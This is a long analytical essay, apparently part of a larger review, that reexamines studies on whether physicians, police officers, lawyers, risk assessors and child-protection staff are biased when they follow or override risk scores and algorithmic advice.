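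Physicians normally tested 9.0 percent of breathless patients for pulmonary embolism. In the 10 days after they diagnosed one, the rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the 10 days before (95 percent confidence interval 0.4 to 2.3), an increase of about 15 percent. The rate didn't rise after they diagnosed a collapsed lung, and they didn't order more thyroid tests or hand X-rays after diagnosing an embolism. Their patients' measured characteristics didn't change either.

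Fear of blame is a less likely explanation here than in the bail studies, because patients can't bring civil malpractice suits against these physicians, but it can't be ruled out in medicine generally. Ly also describes research in which physicians briefly ordered more scans just after somebody filed an injury report against a colleague in the same practice. Like a judge who hears about another judge's release, those physicians hadn't treated the injured patient, but they may have worried that they would be reported next.

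Whether the extra testing for embolism was a bias depends partly on how quickly it stopped. Morgenstern (2022), in *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine*, argues that physicians who had learned to recognise the condition better would have kept testing more, but their testing returned to normal after 10 days. This would be a good argument if the return to normal were certain, because the physicians saw a breathless patient about once every 16 days on average, so most would have had almost no new evidence in those 10 days.

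But Ly's results suggest that the effect may have lasted longer than 10 days. The changes in the five later 10-day periods weren't statistically significant, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the first. Over the full 60 days after a diagnosis, testing was 0.87 points higher than in the 60 days before. If the whole increase had occurred in the first 10 days and patients arrived at a steady rate, the average increase would have been only about 0.23 points (1.4 / 6). For the average to reach 0.87, testing must have been nearly 0.8 points higher, on average, over the other 50 days. This calculation is rough because the two estimates use different baselines, but it leaves little basis for saying that the effect vanished after 10 days.

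A reader of Morgenstern's review raised another objection. After seeing an embolism, a physician might start taking the disease as seriously as she should have all along, and her later decline in testing might be a mistaken return to old habits. Morgenstern conceded that the study can't show which level of testing gave patients better care, though he is almost certain that physicians test for embolism too much.

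Ly doesn't take a position on whether the extra tests were excessive, and there is evidence on both sides. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* reports one embolism for every 10 to 20 suspected cases. *Utilization of CT Pulmonary Angiography in Suspected Pulmonary Embolism* describes the condition as both underdiagnosed and overinvestigated, and attributes 94 percent of deaths from it to missed diagnoses. The extra tests amounted to roughly one more per 70 patients. A slight, reasonable change in a physician's estimates could have caused that increase if enough patients were close to her threshold for testing.

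*Bias may affect testing for pulmonary embolism*, a later study, offers better evidence of error. Emergency physicians were a third less likely to test for an embolism when the stated reason for the visit, which they read before seeing the patient, mentioned the patient's known heart failure. Yet patients with and without that note were equally likely to have an embolism within 30 days. The physicians seem to have overestimated how well heart failure explained the breathlessness. This is closer to confirmation bias than to recall bias, because the first explanation they saw seems to have made them less inclined to check for another.

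### Treatment that doesn't follow a calculated risk

None of these field studies records a physician receiving a risk score and rejecting it. They show that a recent case can change what physicians do, but not that it makes them distrust a tool. Ly came closest, since physicians at the time commonly learned the Wells score, a scoring rule for embolism. Ly used four of its seven factors to adjust for differences between patients, but had no information on whether physicians had calculated the score, and many may not have. In *I Can't Find Anything Wrong*, an interview study of 28 family physicians, having previously missed an embolism was one of the things that made physicians suspect another, and they didn't use scoring rules.

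In a study of heart patients in Brazil, by contrast, the physicians had a score, but the researchers didn't measure what else influenced them. Carvalhal, de Souza and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Influence of Known Prognostic Markers on the Cardiologist's Decision*, followed 570 patients with a suspected heart attack or unstable angina in one coronary care unit. The unit required its cardiologists to calculate the GRACE score, which predicts the chance of death. The cardiologists then chose whether to send the patient straight for an invasive examination of the coronary arteries or wait to see if other tests or the patient's condition made it necessary.

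The score had no visible relationship with whether cardiologists went straight to the invasive examination. The average score was 118 among patients for whom they did and 116 among the others (p = 0.64). Cardiologists chose the invasive approach for 68 percent of low-risk patients, 77 percent of intermediate-risk patients and 73 percent of high-risk patients. Yet the score predicted deaths in hospital well, ranking patients who died above those who survived 87 percent of the time. The equivalent figure for the PSA in predicting new arrests is 65 percent.

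Cardiologists did respond to some of the facts that the GRACE score already counts. They were more likely to choose the invasive approach if a blood test showed heart damage or the electrocardiogram showed a particular abnormality. Carvalhal and colleagues suspect that physicians react to one striking sign instead of weighing everything together. If so, they resemble the bail judges who gave extra weight to probation when the algorithm had already counted it.

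There are also good reasons to depart from the score. GRACE predicts who will die, not who will benefit from an invasive procedure. Age raises the score considerably, but older patients may be more likely to suffer complications. The cardiologists were less likely to choose the invasive approach for patients with low haemoglobin, which may be a sign of frailty and isn't usually included in such scores. Carvalhal and colleagues accept that individual circumstances and preferences justify some overrides, but doubt that they could justify enough to erase the relationship between risk and treatment.

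The study can't settle this because it didn't record the cardiologists' initial opinions, their recent cases or their own estimates of risk. Recall bias, confirmation bias, a reasonable focus on who would benefit, and indifference to the score could all produce the same averages. The results also come from one hospital unit, so they don't show how cardiologists behave elsewhere.

Prescribing in Britain shows a looser version of the same pattern. *Patterns of Warfarin Use in Subgroups of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation* (Mohammed, Marshall and colleagues, 2013) classified 50,361 patients in 430 general practices by their risk of stroke. Warfarin use rose with risk, but only from 37.0 percent of low-risk patients to 54.9 percent of high-risk ones. The researchers calculated these risks from records, so the figures don't show that the physicians knew the score and overruled it.

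An experiment connecting the two kinds of evidence would have to vary both whether physicians have just seen a vivid case and whether the next patient comes with a low risk score. None of the studies described here does this. Judging by the problems and biases listed, neither does any of the 20 studies of physicians tabulated in *Cognitive biases associated with medical decisions* (Saposnik, Redelmeier and colleagues, 2016). Mamede's 2010 experiment, with 36 participants, is the smallest of the 20. Saposnik and colleagues rated 12 of the studies as low quality. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* (Awanzo and Thompson, 2025) reviewed 16 articles on critical care and found only two that reported availability bias. One relied on interviews with physicians. The other used a registry of patients who had to move to intensive care after an initial misjudgement,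 and availability bias was the least common of the four main biases it identified.

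## Police officers, psychologists and civil servants given advice they disagree with

None of the field studies of physicians recorded a moment when a tool contradicted someone's judgement. An experimenter can create one by writing a case that most professionals would handle one way and having a tool recommend the other. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen did this with 124 Dutch police officers in *‘Just like I thought’* (2023). They concluded that officers trust and follow advice that confirms what they already think. The officers did trust such advice more, but an unbiased officer would too, and their decisions support the conclusion less well than their trust ratings do.

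### Dutch police officers and a suggested escape route

The officers answered an online survey in May and early June 2021. They read up to three invented cases in random order: a burglary, the robbery of a cash machine and a stabbing. In each case the suspects had just fled, and the officer had to choose between two places to intercept them. A fictional AI system, modelled on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of the two. Four local departments forwarded the survey to about 400 officers. Of the 152 who responded, 124 completed at least one case, and the published results use 294 of their answers.

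The researchers randomly varied which place the system recommended and whether it gave an explanation, in a 2×2 design with four groups. They called a recommendation congruent if it matched the choice they expected officers to make anyway. They based that expectation on interviews with police officers, which they held while designing the cases. Officers said, for example, that people who rob cash machines almost always escape by highway in a fast car. Recommending the place near the highway entrance was therefore congruent, and recommending the other place was incongruent.

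So congruence depended on what officers in general were likely to think, not on what each participant thought. The researchers checked it by asking participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how well the recommendation fitted their professional judgement. *Can explainable AI mitigate decision-making errors induced by algorithms* (Selten, 2021), the master's thesis that first reported the experiment, breaks down the answers, which imply averages of about 5.2 for congruent advice and 4.2 for incongruent advice. Since 4 is the midpoint, the typical officer didn't clearly disagree even with the incongruent advice.

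The researchers measured trust as the average of five ratings, also from 1 to 7. Officers rated how far they trusted that the AI had used the correct information, given a correct recommendation, assessed the situation honestly and used all relevant information, and how far they trusted the recommendation overall. Compliance meant choosing the recommended place. The table shows average trust.

| | No explanation | Explanation |
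|---|---|---|
| Incongruent advice | 4.73 | 4.98 |
| Congruent advice | 5.26 | 5.25 |

Selten and colleagues estimate that officers' trust was 0.38 points higher for advice that matched their own judgment (95 percent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62), after adjusting for the fact that most officers answered more than once. This difference is about a third of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much individual ratings vary.

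The true effect of disagreement may be larger, because some officers who received "incongruent" advice would have chosen that place anyway.

Each extra point of trust in a recommendation was associated with about 28 percent higher odds that an officer would choose the recommended place (p = 0.045). But an officer who already favours a place will tend to trust advice to go there and would probably have chosen it anyway, so this association doesn't show that trust changed anyone's decision.

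### Why an unbiased officer would trust congruent advice more

Selten and colleagues asked whether officers would defer to the system (automation bias) or trust it only when it agreed with them (confirmation bias). A third possibility is rational updating, which would also lead officers to place more trust in advice that matches their own judgment, because surprising advice should somewhat reduce confidence in its source.

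Suppose an officer is 80 percent sure that the robbers took the highway, and he knows that the system picks the right place 70 percent of the time. If it recommends the highway, he should become 90 percent sure. If it recommends the other place, he should still be 63 percent sure of the highway, which leaves a 37 percent chance that the recommendation is right. One item on the trust scale was whether the AI had given a correct recommendation. If he answered honestly, he would give the congruent advice a much higher rating on that item, even though he gave the system the same weight both times.

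He should also reject the advice he disagrees with, since the highway is still the better choice. But if the system were right 85 percent of the time, his confidence in the highway should fall to 41 percent, and he should go to the other place. Whether rejecting the advice is a mistake therefore depends on the system's accuracy.

The officers had no figure for the system's accuracy, but they read in their instructions that it had usually estimated escape routes better than a human in tests. They were asked to take its advice seriously, though they were also told that their own knowledge, experience and intuition remained important. An officer who believed the claim about the tests had a good reason to follow the system most of the time. But an officer might also have doubted the claim, or thought that a system that was better on average would add little in a case as obvious as this one. Nobody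 can calculate how far such an officer should have changed his mind.

The experiment would have tested confirmation bias if it had stated the system's accuracy, such as "right in 70 of 100 past pursuits", and asked each officer how likely each route was before and after the recommendation. The system would also have to be equally reliable whichever place it recommended. If an officer's estimate for his preferred route then rose from 80 to 90 percent when the system agreed, but fell only to 75 percent when it disagreed, he would have multiplied the odds by 2.25 in the first case and divided them by 1.33 in the second. With equal reliability, that difference would mean he was giving too much weight to advice he agreed with, too little to advice he disagreed with, or both.

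A third addition to the experiment would be cases with known answers. The suspects were invented, so there was no correct escape route, and the experiment can't show whether the officers who rejected the advice were wrong. Records of real pursuits in which the police later learned the route could show whether officers did better by following the system or by overruling it.

### What the officers did with the advice

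The thesis also includes a fifth group, which the published article leaves out because it wasn't relevant to the hypotheses. Its members chose between the same two places without a recommendation, so their answers give a rough baseline for how officers choose on their own. The table, calculated from the thesis, shows the share of answers in which officers chose the incongruent place.

| Case | No recommendation | Congruent advice | Incongruent advice |
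|---|---|---|---|
| Burglary | 50% | 31% | 48% |
| Cash machine robbery | 22% | 7% | 32% |
| Stabbing | 8% | 5% | 25% |
| All three | 27% | 14% | 35% |

Officers followed congruent advice in 114 of 132 answers (86 percent) and incongruent advice in 56 of 162 (35 percent). Without a recommendation, 73 percent of answers favoured the congruent place and 27 percent the other, so officers would have appeared to follow the advice at those rates even if they had all ignored it. Most of the gap is therefore not evidence that officers prefer advice they agree with.

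A fairer measure is how far each kind of advice moved officers from that baseline. Selten found that congruent advice had a statistically significant effect on their choices (p = 0.024) and incongruent advice did not (p = 0.258), and took this as evidence of confirmation bias. But a difference in significance doesn't show that the effects differ in size. Congruent advice multiplied the odds of choosing the congruent place by 2.3, and incongruent advice multiplied the odds of choosing the incongruent place by 1.4. By a rough calculation from the counts, these effects differ by less than one standard error, so the difference could easily be chance.

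Even that difference depends on the burglary case, where the labels didn't reliably show whether officers agreed with the advice. Officers without a recommendation split evenly between the two places, and participants didn't rate the "congruent" advice as fitting their judgement significantly better. The case therefore provides little evidence about how officers respond to advice they disagree with.

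In the other two cases, officers chose the incongruent place in 6 of 43 answers without a recommendation (14 percent), in 5 of 90 after congruent advice (6 percent) and in 31 of 110 after incongruent advice (28 percent). The two kinds of advice had nearly equal effects: congruent advice multiplied the odds of choosing the recommended place by about 2.8, and incongruent advice by about 2.4. These numbers are small, and neither effect is statistically significant by itself. Choices also depend on how many officers were close to undecided, so they are an imperfect measure of what officers believed. Still, the share of answers choosing the less obvious place doubled when the system recommended it, which is evidence against the idea that police officers disregard a tool that contradicts them.

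The table may understate the effect of incongruent advice and overstate the effect of congruent advice, because the baseline is flawed. In the burglary case, at least, officers without a recommendation were told that the system rated both routes equally likely. If the other cases used the same wording, it may have persuaded some officers to consider the less obvious place. Officers told nothing about the system's assessment would then have chosen it less than 14 percent of the time.

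The officers may still have been biased. Most of them rejected the incongruent advice, and some may have dismissed it without thought. The experiment can't distinguish those officers from the ones who considered the advice and reasonably preferred their own judgement.

### Explanations that gave officers little to learn

Selten and colleagues expected explanations to increase trust. The estimated increase was 0.13 points, with a confidence interval from a decrease of 0.13 to an increase of 0.40. The result was not statistically significant, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless, since the top of the interval is slightly higher than the estimated effect of congruence. The researchers acknowledge that a larger sample might detect a small effect, though they doubt it would matter much in practice.

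Explanations also made almost no difference to what officers did. They followed incongruent advice in 33 percent of answers when it came with an explanation and in 36 percent when it didn't. For congruent advice, the figures were 87 and 86 percent. The study was again too small to rule out a modest effect. According to Selten, it had a good chance of detecting an effect only if explanations changed the decisions of at least 15 percent of officers.

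The content of the explanations may matter more than the sample size. The explanations were short and used everyday reasons, because earlier research suggested that these work best for people without technical training. In the robbery case, the reason given for the highway was that robbers often flee that way, and the reason for the other place was that waiting there would stop the suspects from escaping into the neighbouring town.

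In the burglary case, the system gave a reason for considering each place and then recommended one, without explaining why one reason outweighed the other. A police officer already knows the first reason, that robbers use highways. The second, that robbers head for the town, may be new to him, but the system didn't indicate how often they do. An officer who had weighed the same two reasons and reached the opposite conclusion had nothing to make him reconsider, so a rational officer and a stubborn one would respond to the explanation in much the same way.

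A more informative explanation would give the officer evidence he lacked, for instance that in 40 similar robberies the suspects took the highway 15 times. A rational officer should change his mind when given this evidence, so not doing so would suggest bias. Selten and colleagues didn't test this kind of explanation, so their experiment doesn't fully support their conclusion that professional intuition is hard to overturn even with well-explained advice.

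Other studies they cite found different effects of explanations. Explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes in a study by Ribeiro and others, but persuaded people to follow incorrect advice in one by van der Waa and others. Both studies used lay participants, who have less knowledge to help them resist an algorithm's advice.

How strictly an organisation expects staff to follow a tool may matter as much as the tool's explanations. Selten and colleagues describe research by Meijer and others on similar predictive policing systems in two countries. Dutch officers treated their system as a "helping hand", while German officers found it harder to depart from their system's recommendations. A lower override rate among German officers would therefore not show that they had less confirmation bias.

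### Advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied selective adherence, in which decision-makers follow an algorithm's advice when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned and are less inclined to follow it when it doesn't. Selten and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments as evidence that people don't simply defer to algorithms. But when Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants, they did not find selective adherence. The pattern may therefore be weaker or less consistent among professionals than the first result suggested.

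When selective adherence does occur, it can have two causes. Suppose a civil servant believes that a certain ethnic group commits more benefit fraud, and she overrides an algorithm's low risk rating for a member of that group. She may have given the rating less weight than she would give an equally reliable high rating, which is confirmation bias. Or she may have given it the correct weight but started from an estimate that was much too high because of her stereotype.

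The remedy depends on the cause. Showing her evidence that the algorithm is accurate would help in the second case, because she would move further from her starting point. It might do little in the first, because she could discount that evidence too. An experiment could tell the causes apart only if it asked for her estimate before showing her the rating.

The same distinction applies to experts who use knowledge instead of stereotypes. Bashkirova and Krpan found that psychologists trusted an AI system's triage recommendations more, and were more likely to accept them, when they matched expert judgement. Triage means deciding how urgently patients need care and what kind. Expert judgement about a patient is real evidence, so a psychologist has good reason to doubt a recommendation that conflicts with it. Higher trust after agreement therefore doesn't prove bias in psychologists or in police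 officers. It would be better evidence of bias if the psychologists had known how often the system was right, or if the patients' later progress had shown which recommendations were mistaken.

### An algorithm that agrees nine times in ten, or once

Trust in one recommendation should depend on whether it seems right, but trust in a tool affects how people treat later cases. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) tested whether people rely more on an algorithm whose past predictions often matched their own. Homophily is the tendency to favour others who resemble oneself.

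Their experiment has most of what the police study lacked. Participants read descriptions of real defendants and predicted whether the police would rearrest them within three years. They gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction before seeing the algorithm's, and could then revise both. The researchers knew the true outcomes and told participants that the algorithm's probabilities were well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70 percent of defendants given a 70 percent chance of rearrest are rearrested.

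To control how often the algorithm agreed with each participant, the researchers built two statistical models that were each right 66 percent of the time but sometimes made opposite predictions. In the hard cases, where the models disagreed, the computer showed the output of one model after the participant had made a prediction, choosing whichever model would agree or disagree as required. Among ten hard cases, the algorithm agreed with some participants nine times, with others five times and with the rest only once. In half of the experimental conditions, participants also learned the true outcome after each case.

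Everyone then judged 15 new cases with help from one model, without learning the outcomes. If disagreement makes people rely less on an algorithm, those who had seen it disagree nine times out of ten should have relied on it least.

The 493 participants showed little sign of this. Their final predictions matched the algorithm's in practically the same share of new cases, however often it had agreed with them before. However, when the algorithm first disagreed with participants who hadn't learned the outcomes, they were 9 percentage points more likely to switch to its prediction if it had previously agreed with them five times rather than once. The evidence for this difference was weak overall (one-sided p < 0.07), though a similar difference was statistically significant among difficult cases alone. Nine agreements didn't increase reliance further.

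A perfect Bayesian might have reacted more strongly than the participants did. Suppose a participant thinks she is right about 60 percent of hard cases, and that the algorithm is equally likely to be right 80 percent of the time or to be guessing. If her mistakes and the algorithm's are unrelated, her confidence that the algorithm is good should rise from 50 to 71 percent after nine agreements in ten, and fall to 26 percent after only one. Participants who didn't know the outcomes therefore had reason to rely more on an algorithm that agreed with them.

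They also had reasons to react less than this example suggests. The researchers had already vouched for the algorithm. The algorithm also displayed a probability with its prediction, and a 52 percent chance of rearrest hardly contradicts someone who expects no rearrest. The lack of a clear reaction isn't necessarily a mistake, but it counts against the idea that people are eager to dismiss an algorithm they disagree with.

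Disagreement may reduce trust in an algorithm more when people feel sure of their own judgment. Fogliato and colleagues note that Lu and Yin (2021) studied such cases and found that people used agreement to judge how reliable an algorithm was, as they should under Bayes' rule. In the example above, one disagreement on a case where the participant is 90 percent sure should lower her opinion of the algorithm about as much as five disagreements on hard cases. An experienced judge who feels certain about a defendant may therefore react to a low score much more strongly than these participants did, without being biased.

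Agreement had a clearer effect on participants' confidence in themselves. Among those who hadn't learned the outcomes, participants with five agreements rated their own predictive ability 0.38 points higher on a five-point scale than those with one. Participants with nine agreements rated themselves about 0.17 points higher still, though this further increase could be due to chance. Neither increase appeared among participants who learned the outcomes.

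The extra confidence was mostly unfounded. Participants were right in only 45 percent of the hard cases, slightly worse than chance. In those cases, an algorithm that agreed with them nine times in ten would have been right about 46 percent of the time, and one that agreed once in ten about 54 percent. Participants couldn't know this without feedback, and in general it is reasonable to feel more confident when an independent source agrees. But the algorithm used the same facts they had read, so its agreement was weaker evidence than a second opinion based on new information. Practitioners who rarely find out whether they were right may feel similarly reassured by a tool that repeats their mistakes.

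Feedback also reduced reliance on the algorithm. Among participants whose earlier predictions had matched the algorithm's only once, about 76 percent of later predictions matched it without feedback and 66 percent with feedback. Participants may have been responding reasonably to the algorithm's mistakes, particularly since the experiment contained many hard cases, or overreacting to mistakes that any tool would make.

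The participants were crowdworkers, and 369 of the 862 recruits failed the attention checks. The researchers divided the rest among 18 conditions, which left few people in each and made small effects hard to detect. They also varied the payments for correct predictions of rearrest and of no rearrest, to see whether people would favour the better-paid answer. Participants predicted rearrest in 57 to 59 percent of cases whatever the payments were, although 90 percent of them could report the payments correctly. Either a difference of 18 cents was too small to matter, or participants weren't thinking about the consequences of different mistakes. A judge who fears a disastrous release has a far stronger incentive, so this result is weak evidence of how judges would behave.

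### Alarming details that the score leaves out

The experiment closest to a harsh override paired a low risk score with a repellent offender. In *Bias is persistent*, Oberlader and Verschuere (2025) asked 308 people, most with no experience of risk assessment, to assess a fictional man who had served a four-year sentence for raping a colleague. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance, which makes it harder to select convenient results afterwards.

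Participants first watched a short video about the BARR-2002R, a real actuarial scale that is points-based, like the PSA, and uses an offender's age at release and criminal history. They scored four of its six items themselves. The researchers then told them that the correct score put the man's risk below average for such offenders, with a 12 percent chance of a new violent or sexual offence within five years and a 20 percent chance of any new offence. Finally, participants said whether their own assessment would be above, below or equal to the score.

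The researchers randomly assigned the participants to three groups. One group saw only the facts needed for the scale. The second also read details chosen to make the man seem dangerous, such as a lack of empathy for his victim, before using the scale. The third read the same details only after using the scale and learning the result. The table shows how many participants departed from the score. In every group, at least 95 percent of the departures were upwards.

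| Group | Participants | Departed from the score |
|---|---|---|
| Facts for the scale only | 106 | 48% |
| Alarming details before the scale | 99 | 76% |
| Alarming details after the scale | 103 | 72% |

The details raised by 28 percentage points the share of participants who departed from the score. Among those who read the details first, 56 of 99 cited facts about this particular man to justify a higher assessment. The effect was larger when the researchers excluded the quarter of participants who had scored the scale incorrectly.

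This is a stronger test than the police study because everyone received the same score with the same stated risk, and the two main groups differed only in the added details. Still, the comparison shows bias only if those details don't predict reoffending. Oberlader and Verschuere call them "task-irrelevant" because the scale doesn't use them, but the scale also doesn't use good information that only the practitioner has.

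The researchers chose morally repugnant behaviour because people tend to treat it as a sign of danger, and they cite work that questions whether it is one. A participant who assumed that a man without empathy is more likely to rape again would be mistaken about the evidence, but might still be combining that belief with the score sensibly. A sharper test would be to tell participants that the details don't predict reoffending and check whether they still raise their estimates. Researchers could also give some participants equally uninformative details that make the man look good. If only the alarming details changed people's estimates, a general belief in the value of extra information couldn't explain the result.

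The study also measured the size of the shift only roughly. Participants chose between "equal", "above" and "strongly above", so someone who raised their estimate of the man's risk from 12 to 14 percent may have given the same answer as someone who raised it to 25 percent. The researchers suggest asking for a percentage in future studies.

Of the 106 people who saw no alarming details, 47 also thought the score was too low. They justified a higher assessment with general arguments, for example that more sex offenders reoffend than the scale implies. They may have held an exaggerated view of sex offenders, which Oberlader and Verschuere note is common. Some may have reasoned that many sexual offences never come to the attention of the police, in which case official rates understate reoffending. A study that counted all departures from the score as an effect of the alarming details would have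 overstated that effect by a factor of more than two.

The order in which people learned the facts made little difference. The researchers had hoped that people who used the scale first would form a calm initial view and then resist the alarming details. Those people departed from the scale only 4 percentage points less often, and by a rough calculation the true effect could be anywhere from a 16-point reduction to a small increase.

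This result is disappointing for reducing bias, but it helps identify which bias was at work. If confirmation bias had been strong, participants who saw a low score first should have discounted the alarming details that followed, but they seem to have given those details nearly full weight. The upward shift therefore seems to come more from overestimating the importance of the details than from holding on to a first impression. However, every participant knew about the rape before seeing the score, and this may already have fixed their first impression.

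It is uncertain whether trained psychologists would respond in the same way. Oberlader and Verschuere expect so, because they regard the underlying mental processes as universal, but specialists may know that a lack of empathy is a poor predictor. Several studies they cite give some reason for concern. Professionals who overrode actuarial scales almost always raised the risk rating, and their overrides made the final predictions less accurate. If they had been acting on good information that the scales lacked, the predictions should have become more accurate. However, these comparisons can understate the professionals' accuracy if offenders they rate as dangerous are supervised more closely and therefore reoffend less.

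In a 2013 experiment by Daniel Murrie and others, trained practitioners assessed offenders for what they believed was either the prosecution or the defence. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution rated the same offender as more likely to reoffend. The client's identity isn't evidence about the offender, so neither private information nor reasonable doubt about the tool can explain the difference. The difference was smaller with a highly standardised scale than with one that left more to the assessor's judgement, but it didn't disappear.

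## Child protection staff and lawyers given low or mistaken scores

American child protection agencies receive about four million reports of suspected abuse or neglect each year. They can't visit every family, so staff decide which families to investigate using the caller's account, the family's records and, at some agencies, a risk score. A harsh override in child protection means investigating a family, or taking a child into care, despite a low score. Researchers can learn more about these decisions than about bail decisions, because a child can appear in hospital records whether or not anyone investigated the family.

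### Lawyers deciding whether to remove a child

Judges have the final say on taking a child into care, but they and the lawyers in these cases don't normally see the agency's score. *Child welfare predictive risk models and legal decision making* (Trail, 2024) tested how they might respond to one. About 250 people took part, nearly all of them lawyers with experience of child welfare or juvenile cases. Only 10 were judges and 13 were law students.

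Each participant read two cases based on real disputes in Texas. One was about Jonas, a ten-year-old whose mother may have neglected him and his medical care, and the other was about Carlos, a five-year-old who may also have been neglected. Participants took the role of judge and rated, on a six-point scale, how likely they would be to take the child into state custody, place him in a foster home, or leave him with his mother. They then saw a randomly chosen low, medium or high score from a model described as 90 percent accurate, and answered the same questions again.

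The table shows how much the score changed the second answer, in points on the scale, among people who had given the same first answer.

| Decision | Medium score compared with low | High score compared with low |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas: state custody | +0.29 | +0.61 |
| Jonas: foster home | +0.17 | +0.72 |
| Jonas: stay with mother | −0.31 | −0.88 |
| Carlos: state custody | +0.37 | +0.79 |
| Carlos: foster home | +0.35 | +0.78 |
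| Carlos: stay with mother | −0.31 | −0.78 |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the effect of a medium score on placing Jonas in a foster home. The figures in the paper's appendix differ from these by up to about 0.1. Trail concludes that high scores consistently changed decisions, and that medium and low scores did so less consistently.

The experiment can't support that ranking, because every participant saw a score. Most of the evidence that low scores had an effect is the same difference between the high-score and low-score groups that suggests high scores had one. That difference could come entirely from high scores pushing lawyers towards removal, or entirely from low scores reassuring them. For the same reason, the results don't show that a medium score makes lawyers more inclined to remove a child than no score would. A group that answered twice without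 seeing a score would have settled these questions. The average change between the first and second answers in each group might also have settled them, but the paper doesn't report it.

If low scores did have less influence than high ones, there could be a good reason. In Kentucky, for example, a violence flag on the PSA was much stronger evidence than the absence of one, so an unbiased person would react to it more strongly. The description "90 percent accurate" doesn't show how informative a low score was. If 10 percent of children come to harm, a tool that rates every child low-risk is right 90 percent of the time, but its low scores give no information about which children are safer.

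Lawyers might also favour removal despite a low score because they consider leaving a child in danger the worse mistake. The experiment didn't measure how likely they thought harm was, so its results can't distinguish this caution from doubt about the score.

Confirmation bias would give low scores too little influence on people who first favoured removal, and high scores too little influence on people who first opposed it. The published model doesn't test for this pattern because it assumes that a given score shifts everyone by the same amount. First answers were the best predictor of second answers, but they would also be if people held firm initial views and updated them correctly.

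A questionnaire measured whether participants put more weight on child safety or on keeping families together, on a scale from −40 to 40. In Jonas's case, among people who gave the same first answer on custody, those 40 points closer to the safety end gave a second answer about 0.4 points higher. That is about as large as the difference between people given a medium score and people given a low one. People may have interpreted the score in line with their values. But a single rating is an imprecise measure of someone's initial view, so the questionnaire may instead reflect differences in initial views that the rating missed. In Carlos's case, the relationship for custody was weaker and not statistically significant.

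### A checklist against confirmation bias

Trail didn't measure bias directly, and the two cases had no known correct answer. Wilkins and Meindl (2021), in *A Randomised Controlled Trial of a 'Checklist' Intervention to Mitigate Confirmation Bias*, measured both bias and accuracy but gave no one a risk score. They recruited social workers in England online and analysed answers from 88 people, one of them a student.

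Participants read summaries of real referrals to one local authority and forecast what happened next, such as whether the child came into care within 12 weeks or someone made another referral within six months. After two cases, the researchers randomly assigned half the participants to use a checklist while making recommendations about a separate, invented family. Its eight questions included whether they had looked for information that contradicted their recommendations, and whether they would recommend the same for a family of a different ethnicity or social class. Everyone then made forecasts for two more cases. The control group saw the checklist only after all the measurements.

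The researchers measured forecasting with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect accuracy to 2 for being completely certain and wrong. Someone who gives an event an 80 percent chance scores 0.08 if it happens and 1.28 if it doesn't. To measure confirmation bias, they used the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle. Participants see one side of each of four cards and a rule, such as that any card with a circle on one side is yellow on the other. To test the rule, they should turn over the circle and the red card, since only those can prove it wrong. Turning over the yellow card is a mistake because nothing on its back could disprove the rule.

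The average Brier score improved from 0.44 to 0.41 with the checklist, while the control group's went from 0.44 to 0.45. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.23). The groups also didn't differ significantly on the card task (p = 0.38). Since the checklist didn't measurably reduce bias, the trial can't show whether reducing bias improves forecasts.

People with less bias on the card task made slightly better forecasts, but the correlation was only 0.10. With so few participants, the true correlation could be as high as about 0.3, or it could be zero. The trial was also too small to show that the checklist doesn't work. The target was 157 participants, and by a rough calculation the trial had about a one in five chance of detecting an improvement in forecasting as large as the one estimated.

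Even a clear result might not have applied to overrides. The card task tests which evidence people look for, not how much weight they give to a score they have already seen. Many of the forecasts were about what social services would do, such as whether they would draw up a protection plan, so a good forecaster might simply know how the agency works. Wilkins and Meindl conclude that a useful intervention would need to be much more thorough than a short online exercise.

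### Hotline staff shown the wrong score

A computer fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided a natural test of how staff respond to mistaken scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied the county's child protection hotline, which introduced a risk tool in August 2016. The tool scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chances that someone will report the child again and that the agency will place the child in care. If the placement score is 18 or more, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, which staff can skip only with a supervisor's approval.

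Because of the fault, the tool sometimes read a family's past involvement with public services as zero. Most of the scores it displayed were correct or nearly correct, but some were far too low and others too high. The researchers later recalculated the scores staff should have seen. They left out reports that the law required staff to investigate and reports about families already under investigation.

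When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, staff investigated almost 60 percent of reports whose correct score was higher and about 30 percent of the rest. They investigated 66 percent of all reports labelled mandatory, but 57 percent of those labelled that way by mistake.

This is good evidence that some overrides rest on private information. Suppose two reports both display a score of 13, but the correct score for the second is 18. Fear after a recent tragedy, or distrust of algorithms, gives a worker no reason to treat them differently. If staff investigate reports like the second twice as often, they must know something that the displayed score did not reflect. Staff had the caller's account and could look up the family's correct history in the county's records.

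The outcomes of the investigations also suggest that these decisions were sensible. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the agency later provided services to more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15 percent of the others.

The study doesn't show that staff noticed the mistakes, because staff who ignored the tool and read every file carefully would also have investigated the riskier families more often. De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that staff did use the tool, because their decisions followed the correct scores more closely after it was introduced. For reports that should have had the mandatory label, the investigation rate rose from 58 to 71 percent, although the overall rate stayed at about 45 percent. But staff investigated these reports about equally often whatever score they saw, even when the placement score was more than 12 points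 too low, so the displayed score can't fully explain the rise.

Some of the recalculated scores also changed because the records had changed, for example when staff later identified a different adult as the suspected abuser. If an investigation uncovered that information, it may have raised the "correct" score and made staff look more perceptive than they were. The researchers think these record changes affected the scores less than the fault did.

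A score that leaves out part of a family's history is also easier to improve on than one that includes it, so staff who can improve on an incomplete score may have nothing to add to a correct one. The decision to provide services isn't a direct measure of harm. Caseworkers make that decision only after visiting a family, so the study can't show how many children were in danger in the families nobody visited.

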